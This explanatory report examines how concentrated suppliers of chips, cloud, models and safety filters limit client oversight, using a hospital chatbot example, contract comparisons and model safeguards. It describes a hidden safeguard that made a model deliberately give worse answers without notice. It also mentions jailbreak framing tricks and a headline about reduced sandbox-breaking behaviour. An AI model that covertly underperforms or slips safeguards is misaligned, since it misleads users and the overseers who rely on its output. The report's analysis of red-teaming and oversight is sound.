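# How concentrated suppliers of compute, models and safety tools affect the safety and oversight available to their clients

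## Suppliers, client organisations and the concentration of supply

Few organisations that use advanced artificial intelligence build it themselves. A bank, a hospital or a government department usually rents a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs it on a cloud company's computers, and buys software that filters and records the model's output. Suppliers are the companies that sell chips, computing power, models or safety software. Client organisations, or clients, are the organisations that use these things or build products on them. A model provider is a supplier that develops a general-purpose model and offers access to it.

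Training a model of this kind often costs more than $100 million, according to *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements. No hospital will spend that on answering patients' questions, so renting makes sense. A large supplier can also fix a fault once for all its clients. But if the system gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient will complain to the hospital, while the cause may lie in a component that the hospital does not own and cannot inspect. The hospital's oversight, meaning its ability to see what the system does, judge it, and correct or stop it, therefore depends on what its suppliers show it and let it do. That depends on contracts, technical controls and whether the hospital could credibly threaten to switch suppliers, so the number and size of suppliers matter for safety as well as prices.

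### One request, from the chatbot to the chip

A hospital might have a chatbot on its website for people recovering from surgery. Late one evening, a patient tells it that she takes a blood thinner and that her knee hurts, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe.

Her message goes first to the application, the program behind the chat window, which a software company wrote and sold to the hospital. The application adds instructions for the model (answer only from the hospital's leaflets, send anyone with heavy bleeding to the emergency line) and the two or three leaflets that best match the question. The patient never sees this added text. The hospital chose the leaflets and probably had a say in the instructions. It has more control here than anywhere else in the chain, but the software company can still change the program.

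A safety filter then checks the whole bundle. This is typically a smaller model that scores each message for several kinds of danger, and the software blocks or redirects any that score above a threshold. The software company may have bought the filter from a specialist, and the model provider may run another, so that one message passes through two filters with different owners. A filter tuned to catch people planning an overdose could easily give a high score to an innocent question about combining drugs. How often that happens depends on the threshold, which the hospital may well not set.

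If the message gets through, the model computes a reply. The model provider trained the model, holds its parameters (the numbers that training produced) and decides which version answers. The model runs on machines in a data centre that belongs to a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. That company controls the accounts, the network and the capacity. In some cases it also resells the model, and the hospital's contract is then with the cloud company rather than with the model provider. The machines use chips that Nvidia or one of its few rivals designed and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, very likely made. The chip companies have considerable influence over how many such machines exist and what an hour on one costs, but none over the reply. The reply returns by the same path and reaches the patient a few seconds after she asked.

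*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as the network of organisations that contribute to developing and deploying AI. A company is upstream of another if it provides something that the other's AI work relies on, so TSMC is far upstream and the hospital is far downstream. One company can hold several places in the chain at once, so the hospital may believe it has four suppliers when it has only two. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports on a February 2026 bulletin in which researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found large US technology firms operating in every layer.

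### What a client needs

The hospital has to answer for what the chatbot tells patients, and for that it needs four things.

The hospital needs *information* about what the system consists of, what each part does with patients' data, which faults the suppliers know about, and when something changes. If the chatbot refuses the ibuprofen question, the hospital does not know whom to call unless somebody can tell it whether the application, one of the filters or the model produced the refusal. Legal scholars call this difficulty the "accountability horizon", which Cen and colleagues explain as an organisation's limited view of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with. The hospital may see no further than the software company. According to the descriptions in their dataset, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance gets OpenAI's models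 through a Microsoft licence. A client of IBM may thus rely on OpenAI without ever having dealt with it. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk given while the mapping project was under way, Cen (2025) also reported that confidentiality clauses between pairs of companies hide a great deal.

A client organisation also needs the power to *set limits*, that is, to decide which subjects the chatbot may discuss, with whom, using which data and under what conditions. These limits may need to be stricter or looser than the supplier's default. A hospital, for example, may need looser ones, since a filter that suits the general public can interfere with a conversation about drug doses.

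The hospital also needs the power to *monitor and stop* the chatbot. It must be able to read what the chatbot is telling people, keep records that its own staff can examine, notice when the answers get worse, and switch the chatbot off or pass patients to a nurse. Monitoring and stopping belong together because a log is of little use to patients if only the supplier can act on it.

Finally, the client needs *recourse* when something goes wrong. This may be a repair, help with an investigation, or compensation. If the supplier offers none of these, recourse means exit, the ability to switch to another supplier.

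A client can have some of these and lack others. If the hospital ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines, it could set whatever limits it liked and record everything, but it might have nobody to call when the model went wrong. A large commercial provider might fix a fault quickly without the hospital ever learning what it was. Information, limits and monitoring depend mostly on contracts and engineering, while exit depends on whether the client has an alternative to switch to.

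### Counting suppliers

Economists commonly measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. Four equal companies would give 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large companies disproportionate weight, so the company with 40 per cent adds sixteen times as much to the index as the company with 10 per cent, although it is only four times the size.

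Some authors write shares as fractions, so the index runs from 0 to 1 and the example comes to 0.30. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is then the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same index, here 1/0.30, or about 3.3. A low reciprocal means high concentration.

Cen and colleagues computed the index for the supply chain itself. They searched Google for the names of 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and DeepSeek, together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", month by month from November 2022. A program collected the pages it could reach. A language model then processed every page twice, listing each pair of organisations that the page connected and labelling the connection as an investment, a provision of goods or services, a partnership and so on. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations. After dropping those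 that appeared fewer than three times, merging different names for the same company and removing unclear or irrelevant ties, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. They checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had a label that confused a proposed deal with an established one, though the facts of the deal were correct.

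The concentration figures use only the 3,677 established ties between companies. They include the HHI and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and 1 when a single company has them all.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Held by the top 10% | HHI (0–1) | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
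| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated part of the supply, followed by models. The hardware network has 740 companies, but its connections are as concentrated as those of a market with about 18 equal companies. The model network has 1,204 companies and is as concentrated as a market with about 28 equal companies.

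These numbers are easy to overinterpret because the "shares" are shares of publicly reported relationships, not of revenue. A ten-billion-dollar contract counts the same as a pilot project. A deal counts once in each month that the press reports it, however many articles appear. Microsoft and OpenAI appear as investor and investee in all 48 months from November 2022 to October 2026, and as partners in 47 of them, so one commercial relationship may enter the totals about a hundred times. An unpublicised contract between a hospital and its software company is probably never counted.

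The starting list also affects how concentrated supply appears. A search that begins with 36 names and collects those that appear beside them will find a few well-connected names and many with few connections, even in a market that is not very concentrated. The list is clearly skewed in hardware, where it includes Nvidia but not its competitors AMD and Intel, nor TSMC. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is densest around the large model providers. They also expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration, and the spending figures below suggest they are right about hardware.

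Their claim that concentration is rising is less well supported. They observe that the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and 1/HHI have all trended upwards, but by their own definition a rising 1/HHI means falling concentration. The measures can give opposite results when many small companies enter a market. Suppose four companies have a quarter of the market each, and 96 tiny ones then enter and win 4 per cent between them. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.92, because nearly all the companies are now tiny, while 1/HHI rises slightly, from 4 to 4.3. Something similar may have happened in the network as thousands of small companies joined it. The data support the view that the fringe has grown quickly, but they do not show that fewer companies matter at the centre.

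### Counting money

The best recent spending figures are for cloud services. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports data from the market-research firm Synergy showing that clients spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which uses the same data, lists Oracle and Alibaba with 4 per cent each, SpaceX/xAI with 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 each. The squares of these shares add up to about 1,340, and the many small companies that make up the rest would add only a little, so the market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal companies.

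Concentration among the three largest cloud providers has fallen slightly over the past year. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave their earlier shares as 29, 20 and 13 per cent. Since then, according to Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, AWS has lost three percentage points and Google has gained three, while Anthropic and SpaceX have entered the top ten for the first time. The sum of the three leaders' squared shares, a measure of concentration, fell from 1,410 to 1,293. Only about a third of cloud spending goes on AI-specific services, so the shares for AI work alone could differ.

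Readers will often see a higher figure. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, puts the three companies' share of the cloud market at 74 per cent in 2023. Synergy's figure for the third quarter of 2023 was 61 per cent. The two figures must be based on different definitions of the market, so comparing the 74 per cent with the 61 per cent for 2026 would suggest a decline that did not happen.

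Ownership of AI computing power, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. These figures measure ownership rather than market share, since a company may keep all its chips for its own models. Ownership still affects who could offer capacity to a client or model provider that had lost its supplier.

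Chip supply is far more concentrated. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run these models, at 86 per cent, and TSMC's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at 70 per cent. Both figures come from earlier reports, and Nvidia's share may be lower today because Google has since begun selling its own chips to other data-centre operators in quantities large enough to lift its cloud revenue. Still, on an index that sums squared market shares, an 86 per cent share alone contributes 7,396 points, while the hardware network of Cen and colleagues scores 540 in total. Much of the difference arises because Nvidia's share is measured in dollars, whereas the network is based on counts of announcements.

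The figures for models are the weakest. A survey of 100 executives by the venture-capital firm a16z found that OpenAI takes about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which has money in Anthropic according to AI CERTs' *Evolving LLM Market*, surveyed companies in mid-2025 and put Anthropic's Claude models first, with 32 per cent of the work in regular use against 25 per cent for OpenAI. Both surveys could be accurate, since one measured share of spending and the other share of work, but each investor found its own company in the lead, which casts some doubt on the rankings. It seems safe to say that a handful of providers take most of the business, but not how they rank.

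### Concentration and dependence

Concentration is a property of a market, while dependence is a relationship between one client and one supplier. A client depends on a supplier if it cannot replace that supplier in the time and at the cost its work allows. This can happen even in a market with many suppliers, and a client in a concentrated market may still be able to switch, although people tend to infer dependence from concentration.

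The OECD counted 9 developers offering language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a model typically holds such a position for only a few months. The brief still calls the market highly oligopolistic, but developers are clearly competing for the lead.

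Suppose the hospital signed its contract early in 2024 and has since had clinicians check several hundred of the chatbot's answers, all from one model. It could now in principle turn to dozens of other developers, but it cannot switch quickly because nobody has checked what their models tell patients on blood thinners. The hospital is therefore locked in even though the market has plenty of competition. The OECD brief lists switching costs and user lock-in among the features of the market for AI applications, while also documenting the falling prices. Suppliers can deliberately raise these switching costs. Gambacorta and Shreeti observe that the big cloud companies charge more for moving data out than the transfer costs them, and more than their smaller competitors charge.

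Even in a market with only two suppliers, a client can avoid depending heavily on either by keeping both connected and regularly testing the second. It can then keep operating through a dispute with one of them, though it is still exposed to problems with anything they share, such as a chip manufacturer.

Clients also depend on the companies their suppliers depend on. Pirrone and colleagues describe model developers tied to particular cloud companies by multi-year contracts and by hardware they could not leave without re-engineering their systems. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spread its computing over chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which looks like an attempt to loosen such ties. The hospital has no part in these decisions, but its chatbot stops working if they go badly.

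Concentration leaves clients fewer alternative suppliers and means that one failure affects more of them, though it does not by itself make a client dependent. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe single points of failure, where the effects of an operating error, an attack or a political conflict at one supplier spread across whole industries. A hospital locked in to its supplier has a problem even in a fragmented market, but in a concentrated one thousands of organisations may have the same problem at once and need help from the same supplier.

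Large companies seem to be hedging by using more than one supplier of models. In the a16z survey, as The Decoder reports it, 78 per cent of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 per cent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 per cent used both. These figures do not show whether either model could take over the other's work at short notice. A company may well use one for writing code and the other for answering customers, in which case it depends on both suppliers.

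## What supplier contracts allow and forbid

The hospital's rights against its suppliers come mainly from contracts, which it had no part in writing unless it is a very large client. It accepts a provider's standard terms by clicking a button or starting to use the service.

The model providers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have standard terms similar enough to compare clause by clause. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business access to its Claude models. OpenAI sells to businesses under a *Services Agreement*. The OpenAI entries below follow the May 2025 text, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026. Google's *Google Cloud Terms of Service* (2025) apply to clients that buy its Gemini models through its cloud, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) apply to clients that connect to Gemini directly, through an application programming interface (API). The Google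 entries follow the October 2025 cloud terms except where they name the API.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Client's need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Client follows Anthropic's usage policy | Client follows OpenAI's policies | Client follows Google's usage policy; no "High-Risk Activities" | Setting limits |
| Changes | New terms bind after 30 days | Email notice if an update materially reduces functionality | New terms bind after 30 days; 12 months' notice before ending a service | Information, exit |
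| Warranty | None on the service | Service will match its documentation | None on the service | Recourse |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Recourse |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Recourse |
| Audit | None in the main terms | Copy of security audit reports, once a year | None in the main terms | Information |
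| Bypassing safeguards in tests | Left to the usage policy | Not allowed | Not allowed (API) | Monitoring |
| Building competing models | Not allowed | Not allowed, with exceptions | Not allowed (API) | Exit |
| Suspension | At once, on several grounds | Without notice where necessary | After 24 hours for policy violations, at once on other grounds | Control over stopping |
| Supplier ends contract without cause | 30 days' notice | No such right | 30 days' notice | Exit |

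### Permitted uses and changes

A usage policy can rule out an application. Google does not let clients of the Gemini API use it in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, so the hospital could not run its recovery chatbot through that API. If it bought Gemini through Google Cloud, a different contract would apply, with the ban on "High-Risk Activities" and a requirement to sign a further agreement before US health records enter the system. OpenAI also requires a signed healthcare addendum first. The hospital may not know which contract applies, because it bought the chatbot from a software company. If that company switched to a cheaper way of buying access to the same model, the chatbot could fall outside the permitted uses without any change visible to the hospital.

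Clients are responsible for the results of permitted uses. Anthropic makes them responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit their purpose and where a person should review them. Clients must also warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. The patient who asks about ibuprofen late in the evening would therefore be warned to check the answer elsewhere, when there may be nobody to ask. Google tells API clients to choose appropriate safety settings, but reserves the right to review and approve applications with looser ones. A newspaper that uses Gemini to sort violent reader comments would therefore be responsible for its settings, but might need Google's approval to loosen them.

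The clauses on change mostly cover the terms and availability of the service, rather than the quality of the answers. Suppose OpenAI updates a model and it becomes more fluent but less careful about drug interactions. Its functionality has not obviously fallen, so OpenAI might not owe the client any notice. If OpenAI did send notice, the client would have five business days to decide whether to leave, which is probably less time than clinicians would need to recheck several hundred answers. Google is more generous and promises twelve months' notice before it ends a service, but this doesn't apply when it has to address a security risk or avoid "a substantial economic or material technical burden", and the second exception could cover many situations.

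### What a client can recover

A warranty is a promise about what the buyer will get. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation in all material respects. It does not promise accurate answers or that it will correct defects. Anthropic promises neither accuracy nor uninterrupted service, and Google disclaims nearly every warranty that its contract does not expressly state. If the chatbot gives a patient a wrong answer about her blood thinner, that alone is unlikely to breach any of these contracts.

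The cap on liability limits what even a client with a good claim can recover. Suppose the software company pays $200,000 a year for a model, and a fault in the model costs it $5 million. A cap of twelve months' fees limits its recovery to $200,000, or 4 per cent of the loss. The caps are based on fees already paid, so if the company signed only three months ago and has paid $50,000, it can recover at most 1 per cent. It also has to show that the loss is of a recoverable kind. All three providers exclude lost profits, though OpenAI makes some exceptions. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, which a client would face if it had to switch quickly.

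Such caps remain in use. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the exceptions in OpenAI's January 2026 text, and they match those of May 2025. ConductAtlas also quotes a twelve-month cap in the terms of Cohere, a Canadian model provider. The providers differ in what they leave outside the cap:

- Anthropic exempts only indemnities, meaning promises to defend the other party against somebody else's claim and pay what it costs.
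- OpenAI exempts indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the client's unpaid bills.
- Google exempts indemnities, fraud, infringement of the other party's intellectual property, unpaid bills and anything the law does not allow it to limit.

A client that could prove gross negligence might therefore recover its whole direct loss from OpenAI. The cap would still limit what the client could recover from Anthropic, unless the governing law overrode it, as sometimes happens.

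The cap leaves a larger share of losses uncovered when many organisations depend on one contract. Suppose the software company serves 40 hospitals and pays the model provider $2 million a year. A faulty update costs each hospital $500,000, and all of them claim against the software company, for a total of $20 million. The company can recover at most $2 million from the provider, or $50,000 per hospital, because the cap applies to the whole contract, not to each hospital. The company may well be unable to pay the remaining $18 million.

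Providers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. A provider cannot know whether a client will use a model to write birthday cards or to advise surgical patients, and if it had to insure every client against every loss, it would charge much more or refuse to serve hospitals. The client knows its own use better and can buy insurance for it. This argument is strongest when the client could have prevented the loss, and much weaker when the loss was caused by a change to the model that the client had no means of detecting.

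The indemnities are harder to defend, because all three providers protect clients against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but none promises to protect them against claims that an answer injured someone. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, an API client loses the intellectual property protection for the model's output if the client or its users disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filtering or safety features. This gives the client a reason to leave filters on, even one that refuses legitimate medical questions.

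OpenAI's clients, in turn, indemnify it against claims related to their applications, and Google's clients do much the same. If an injured patient sued OpenAI over the chatbot's answer, the company that built the chatbot might have to defend OpenAI and pay the damages. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the client's liability would be unlimited, while its own claim for a faulty answer would normally be capped at a year's fees. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, covering claims about clients' inputs and prohibited uses. But a patient's question is itself an input, so lawyers could dispute how much narrower it is.

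### Responsibility spread along the chain

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that several organisations, joined by flows of data, now produce the outcome together. Earlier work on accountability had often looked at a single organisation and the many people inside it who shape a system. They introduced the idea of the accountability horizon and connect it with three other difficulties: responsibility divided among companies, the terms on which providers sell AI as a service, and chains that cross national borders, where regulators may have gaps in their powers.

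In the hospital's case, the model provider and the software company control most of what affects an answer, while the hospital is accountable to the patients. Each can truthfully say that another company controlled part of what went wrong. Contracts settle who pays among the parties that signed them, but they do not give the one that pays any more power to prevent the error.

Standard AI contracts make the client responsible for judging the product but give it few rights to the information it would need to judge it well. Contracts for other products may have always divided responsibility in this way, but those products can be easier to judge. A hospital that buys a scalpel, for example, can inspect it, and the scalpel does not change after delivery, as an AI product can.

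### Audits, tests and competing models

OpenAI's audit clause is the most generous of the three, but it only entitles a client to receive the latest independent audit reports on OpenAI's security controls, on written request and at most once a year. The reports are confidential and cover the security of the service, not how the model answers questions. Anthropic and Google incorporate separate data-processing addenda, which usually contain the terms for auditing how a supplier handles personal data. None of these terms lets the hospital send someone to investigate why the chatbot's answers got worse in March.

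Providers have wider rights to inspect their clients. Google may review a client's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, and Anthropic may ask a client to verify its identity and use of the service. Some of this scrutiny is useful, since a provider must be able to catch clients who are building something dangerous.

Clients can at least test the model from the outside by asking it questions, but suppliers restrict how they test its safeguards. OpenAI forbids clients to bypass its safety measures, and Google forbids API clients even to attempt it. The hospital's staff may ask the chatbot directly for a lethal dose of a drug and record the refusal. If they disguise the request as a scene from a novel, as a determined user might, they are arguably trying to bypass a safeguard and could lose the account. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*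 also restrict many models released only as previews. Clients may generally use these for evaluation and testing but may not disclose the output to a third party, which seems to include an outside safety expert. The terms list exceptions for certain models on Google's cloud platform.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that providers' terms and enforcement discouraged independent researchers, who feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The paper proposes two protections for people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour is a provider's promise not to take legal action against them, and a technical safe harbour also protects their accounts from suspension, since they cannot test a model without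 access. Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that providers could offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts they suspend.

Providers have not written protection for good-faith testing into their standard terms. Google's API terms of March 2026 ban users from bypassing safeguards and do not exempt such tests. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 did the same. A provider can still grant permission through a separate policy or research programme. Longpre and colleagues consider such programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because they let a company choose who may test its own product.

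The bans on building competing models have a commercial purpose, but they also affect safety. Suppose the hospital wants a small model of its own as a backup, and trains it on a year of the chatbot's answers. Anthropic forbids clients to train competing models, and OpenAI forbids them to use its output to do so unless it permits an exception. Depending on what counts as competing, the hospital may be unable to use the most convenient training data for reducing its dependence on the supplier. It may have more freedom to train a safety filter on the same answers. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* expressly allowed clients to train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute those models. Anthropic's main terms contain no such exception, so a cautious client would ask for written permission.

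### Suspension and termination

Anthropic may suspend a client if it reasonably believes that the service is under attack, that the client or any of its users has broken the rules, or that continuing would be illegal or materially more expensive. One patient's misuse of a client's chatbot could therefore, in principle, lead to a suspension that affects every patient. Anthropic may also suspend a client if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts Anthropic off. It will try to give notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

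OpenAI's May 2025 terms are gentler. If a user with an account misbehaves, OpenAI may first ask the client to suspend that user. In a security emergency, it will make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. Google's contract gives a client 24 hours to correct a violation of its usage policy. But another clause lets Google suspend immediately for breach of any of a list of restrictions, which include violating that policy, so the client may not always get the 24 hours. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, Google revised its terms in September 2026, and they still allow immediate suspension in some circumstances.

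Fast suspension has a safety purpose. If a thief is using the software company's stolen credentials to attack other people's computers with the model, the provider should be able to cut off access immediately. But the hospital is exposed because the same clause also covers a rise in the provider's costs. Anthropic and Google can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave neither side that right during the agreed term, which protected the client from a sudden exit by the supplier. However, the client's unpaid minimum commitment could fall due on most kinds of early termination, making it expensive for the client to leave.

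### What large clients negotiate

These terms apply to clients that lack the size or the lawyers to get better ones. Any offline agreement that the client has signed overrides Google's cloud contract, and Anthropic will amend its terms in a document that both sides sign. The terms that large clients get are mostly secret. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, a business-software company, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI that reportedly includes a revenue commitment, but the companies did not disclose the terms. ServiceNow may have a higher liability cap than the hospital's software company, or it may have used its bargaining power to get a lower price instead.

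An OpenAI agreement for US government buyers still bans building competing models and bypassing safeguards. An older government version appears to hold the client to the usage policies in force when the agreement began, which would stop OpenAI from tightening the rules partway through. Two documents are limited evidence, but they suggest that a large buyer can get stable terms more easily than freedom to test.

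In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department publicly failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Its officials said they had no interest in either disputed use, but that the law and military policy should set the limits, not a vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.

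In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. In March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the designation and the president's order, finding that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had retaliated unlawfully. In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case.

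Both sides had a point about who should decide. Elected governments normally set the limits on their armed forces, and it would be strange for a software company to do so through its terms of service. But a supplier is also entitled to refuse work that it thinks its product cannot do safely, and it may know more about the product's failures than the client does. If the department had only switched suppliers, the dispute would have been an ordinary commercial one. It did reach an agreement with OpenAI within a day or so of the breakdown, but it also issued the designation, which threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the department itself. A hospital that finds a provider's limits too strict or too loose has no such power and can only ask for an exception or look for another provider.

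## Safeguards and monitoring run by the supplier

A provider can enforce many of its limits in software by checking each request as it arrives, without waiting for anyone to break a contract. The client usually cannot switch these checks off. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards because it thought the model too risky to release without them. The model was the most capable Anthropic had offered to the general public. A few vetted organisations got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed.

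### From the request to the account review

Suppose the hospital's software company moves the recovery chatbot to Fable 5. When the patient asks about ibuprofen, her question goes through Anthropic's safety filters, called classifiers. According to Anthropic, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). They also detect jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

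Anthropic, not the client, sets the threshold for flagging a request. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also stops more innocent people. Anthropic tuned the safeguards on its Fable model to be cautious, and said they were stricter than ideal because it wanted to release the model quickly.

Fable answers the question unless the classifiers flag it. If they do, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Sending a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model is called fallback. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, a client can also choose to have Fable refuse flagged requests. Late in the evening, a patient is probably better off with an answer from a weaker model than with none. But a hospital whose clinicians have tested only Fable might reasonably prefer a refusal.

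Anthropic then stores the question and the answer for 30 days, and automated systems search them for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default none of its staff can read these records. If the software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. If Anthropic concludes that the client or one of its users has broken the rules, the contract lets it suspend the account.

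| Step | What the client can change | What Anthropic decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Which model to request | Which models carry the extra rules |
| Classifier and threshold | Nothing on the standard service | Subjects, thresholds and updates |
| Flagged request | Whether Fable refuses or another model answers | Which model answers |
| Storage | Whether to allow it, and so whether to use Fable; some clients can now hold the records themselves | The 30-day minimum |
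| Search for patterns | Nothing | What counts as suspicious |
| Review of flagged records | Some clients can now use their own staff | Whether the account stays open |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, even for clients with a special storage arrangement. A client can make its chatbot stricter by adding another filter, but it can make the chatbot looser only if Anthropic admits it to a programme for vetted users.

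### How often fallback happens

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average across all users, most of whom were presumably not asking about medicine. Because Anthropic was not yet sure which biology questions were dangerous, it had Fable fall back to Opus 4.8 for most requests related to biology and chemistry. A hospital could therefore have seen a much higher rate than 5 per cent. Its clinicians would have had to check Opus 4.8's answers as well as Fable's, including on the medical questions that matter most to patients.

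The classifiers are more likely to wrongly interrupt a long task than a short one. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, may call the model hundreds of times. If the classifiers wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of calls, and these errors are independent, the chance that all 500 calls in a task get through is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. The task therefore has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one interruption.

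In practice, false flags are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on the subject. Suppose instead that one task in a hundred concerns drug toxicity and has 10 per cent of its calls wrongly flagged, while the other 99 have none. The average is still 0.1 per cent of calls, but the drug toxicity task is interrupted about 50 times, which probably makes Fable useless for it. A client can learn very little from an average rate unless the client knows how closely its own work resembles everyone else's.

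Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In November it released Fable 5.2. Anthropic's figures from early testing, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), show about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 per cent and biology blocks down about 40 per cent. If false flags also fell by 55 per cent, the chance of interruption in the 500-call example would drop from 39 to about 20 per cent.

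Legitimate work still triggers fallback. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff describes an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to harden an application against attack went to Opus 4.8. He also points out that the 55 per cent reduction in false positives was measured in Anthropic's own trials and does not show how likely any particular user is to be refused. Flagged biology requests now go to a newer model, Opus 5. This change is probably an improvement for the hospital, but Opus 5 is also a third model whose answers the clinicians have not checked.

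### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that operated without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety disclosure document. When Anthropic's software detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, the model deliberately gave a worse answer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

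Anthropic imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up the work of those most willing to break its terms. In a statement to developers, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand many attempts, and building one takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

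This is a real trade-off, but it deprives the client of information. Suppose the software company asks Fable to help train a small backup model for the hospital, and the classifier misclassifies this as frontier development. The code runs, but the backup model turns out badly. The engineers may blame their data, or conclude that Fable is bad at this kind of work, and spend weeks on the wrong problem. A notice would have told them the cause immediately. Clients also had no good way to check the 0.03 per cent figure, because they could not see when the safeguard had acted and so could not count its mistakes.

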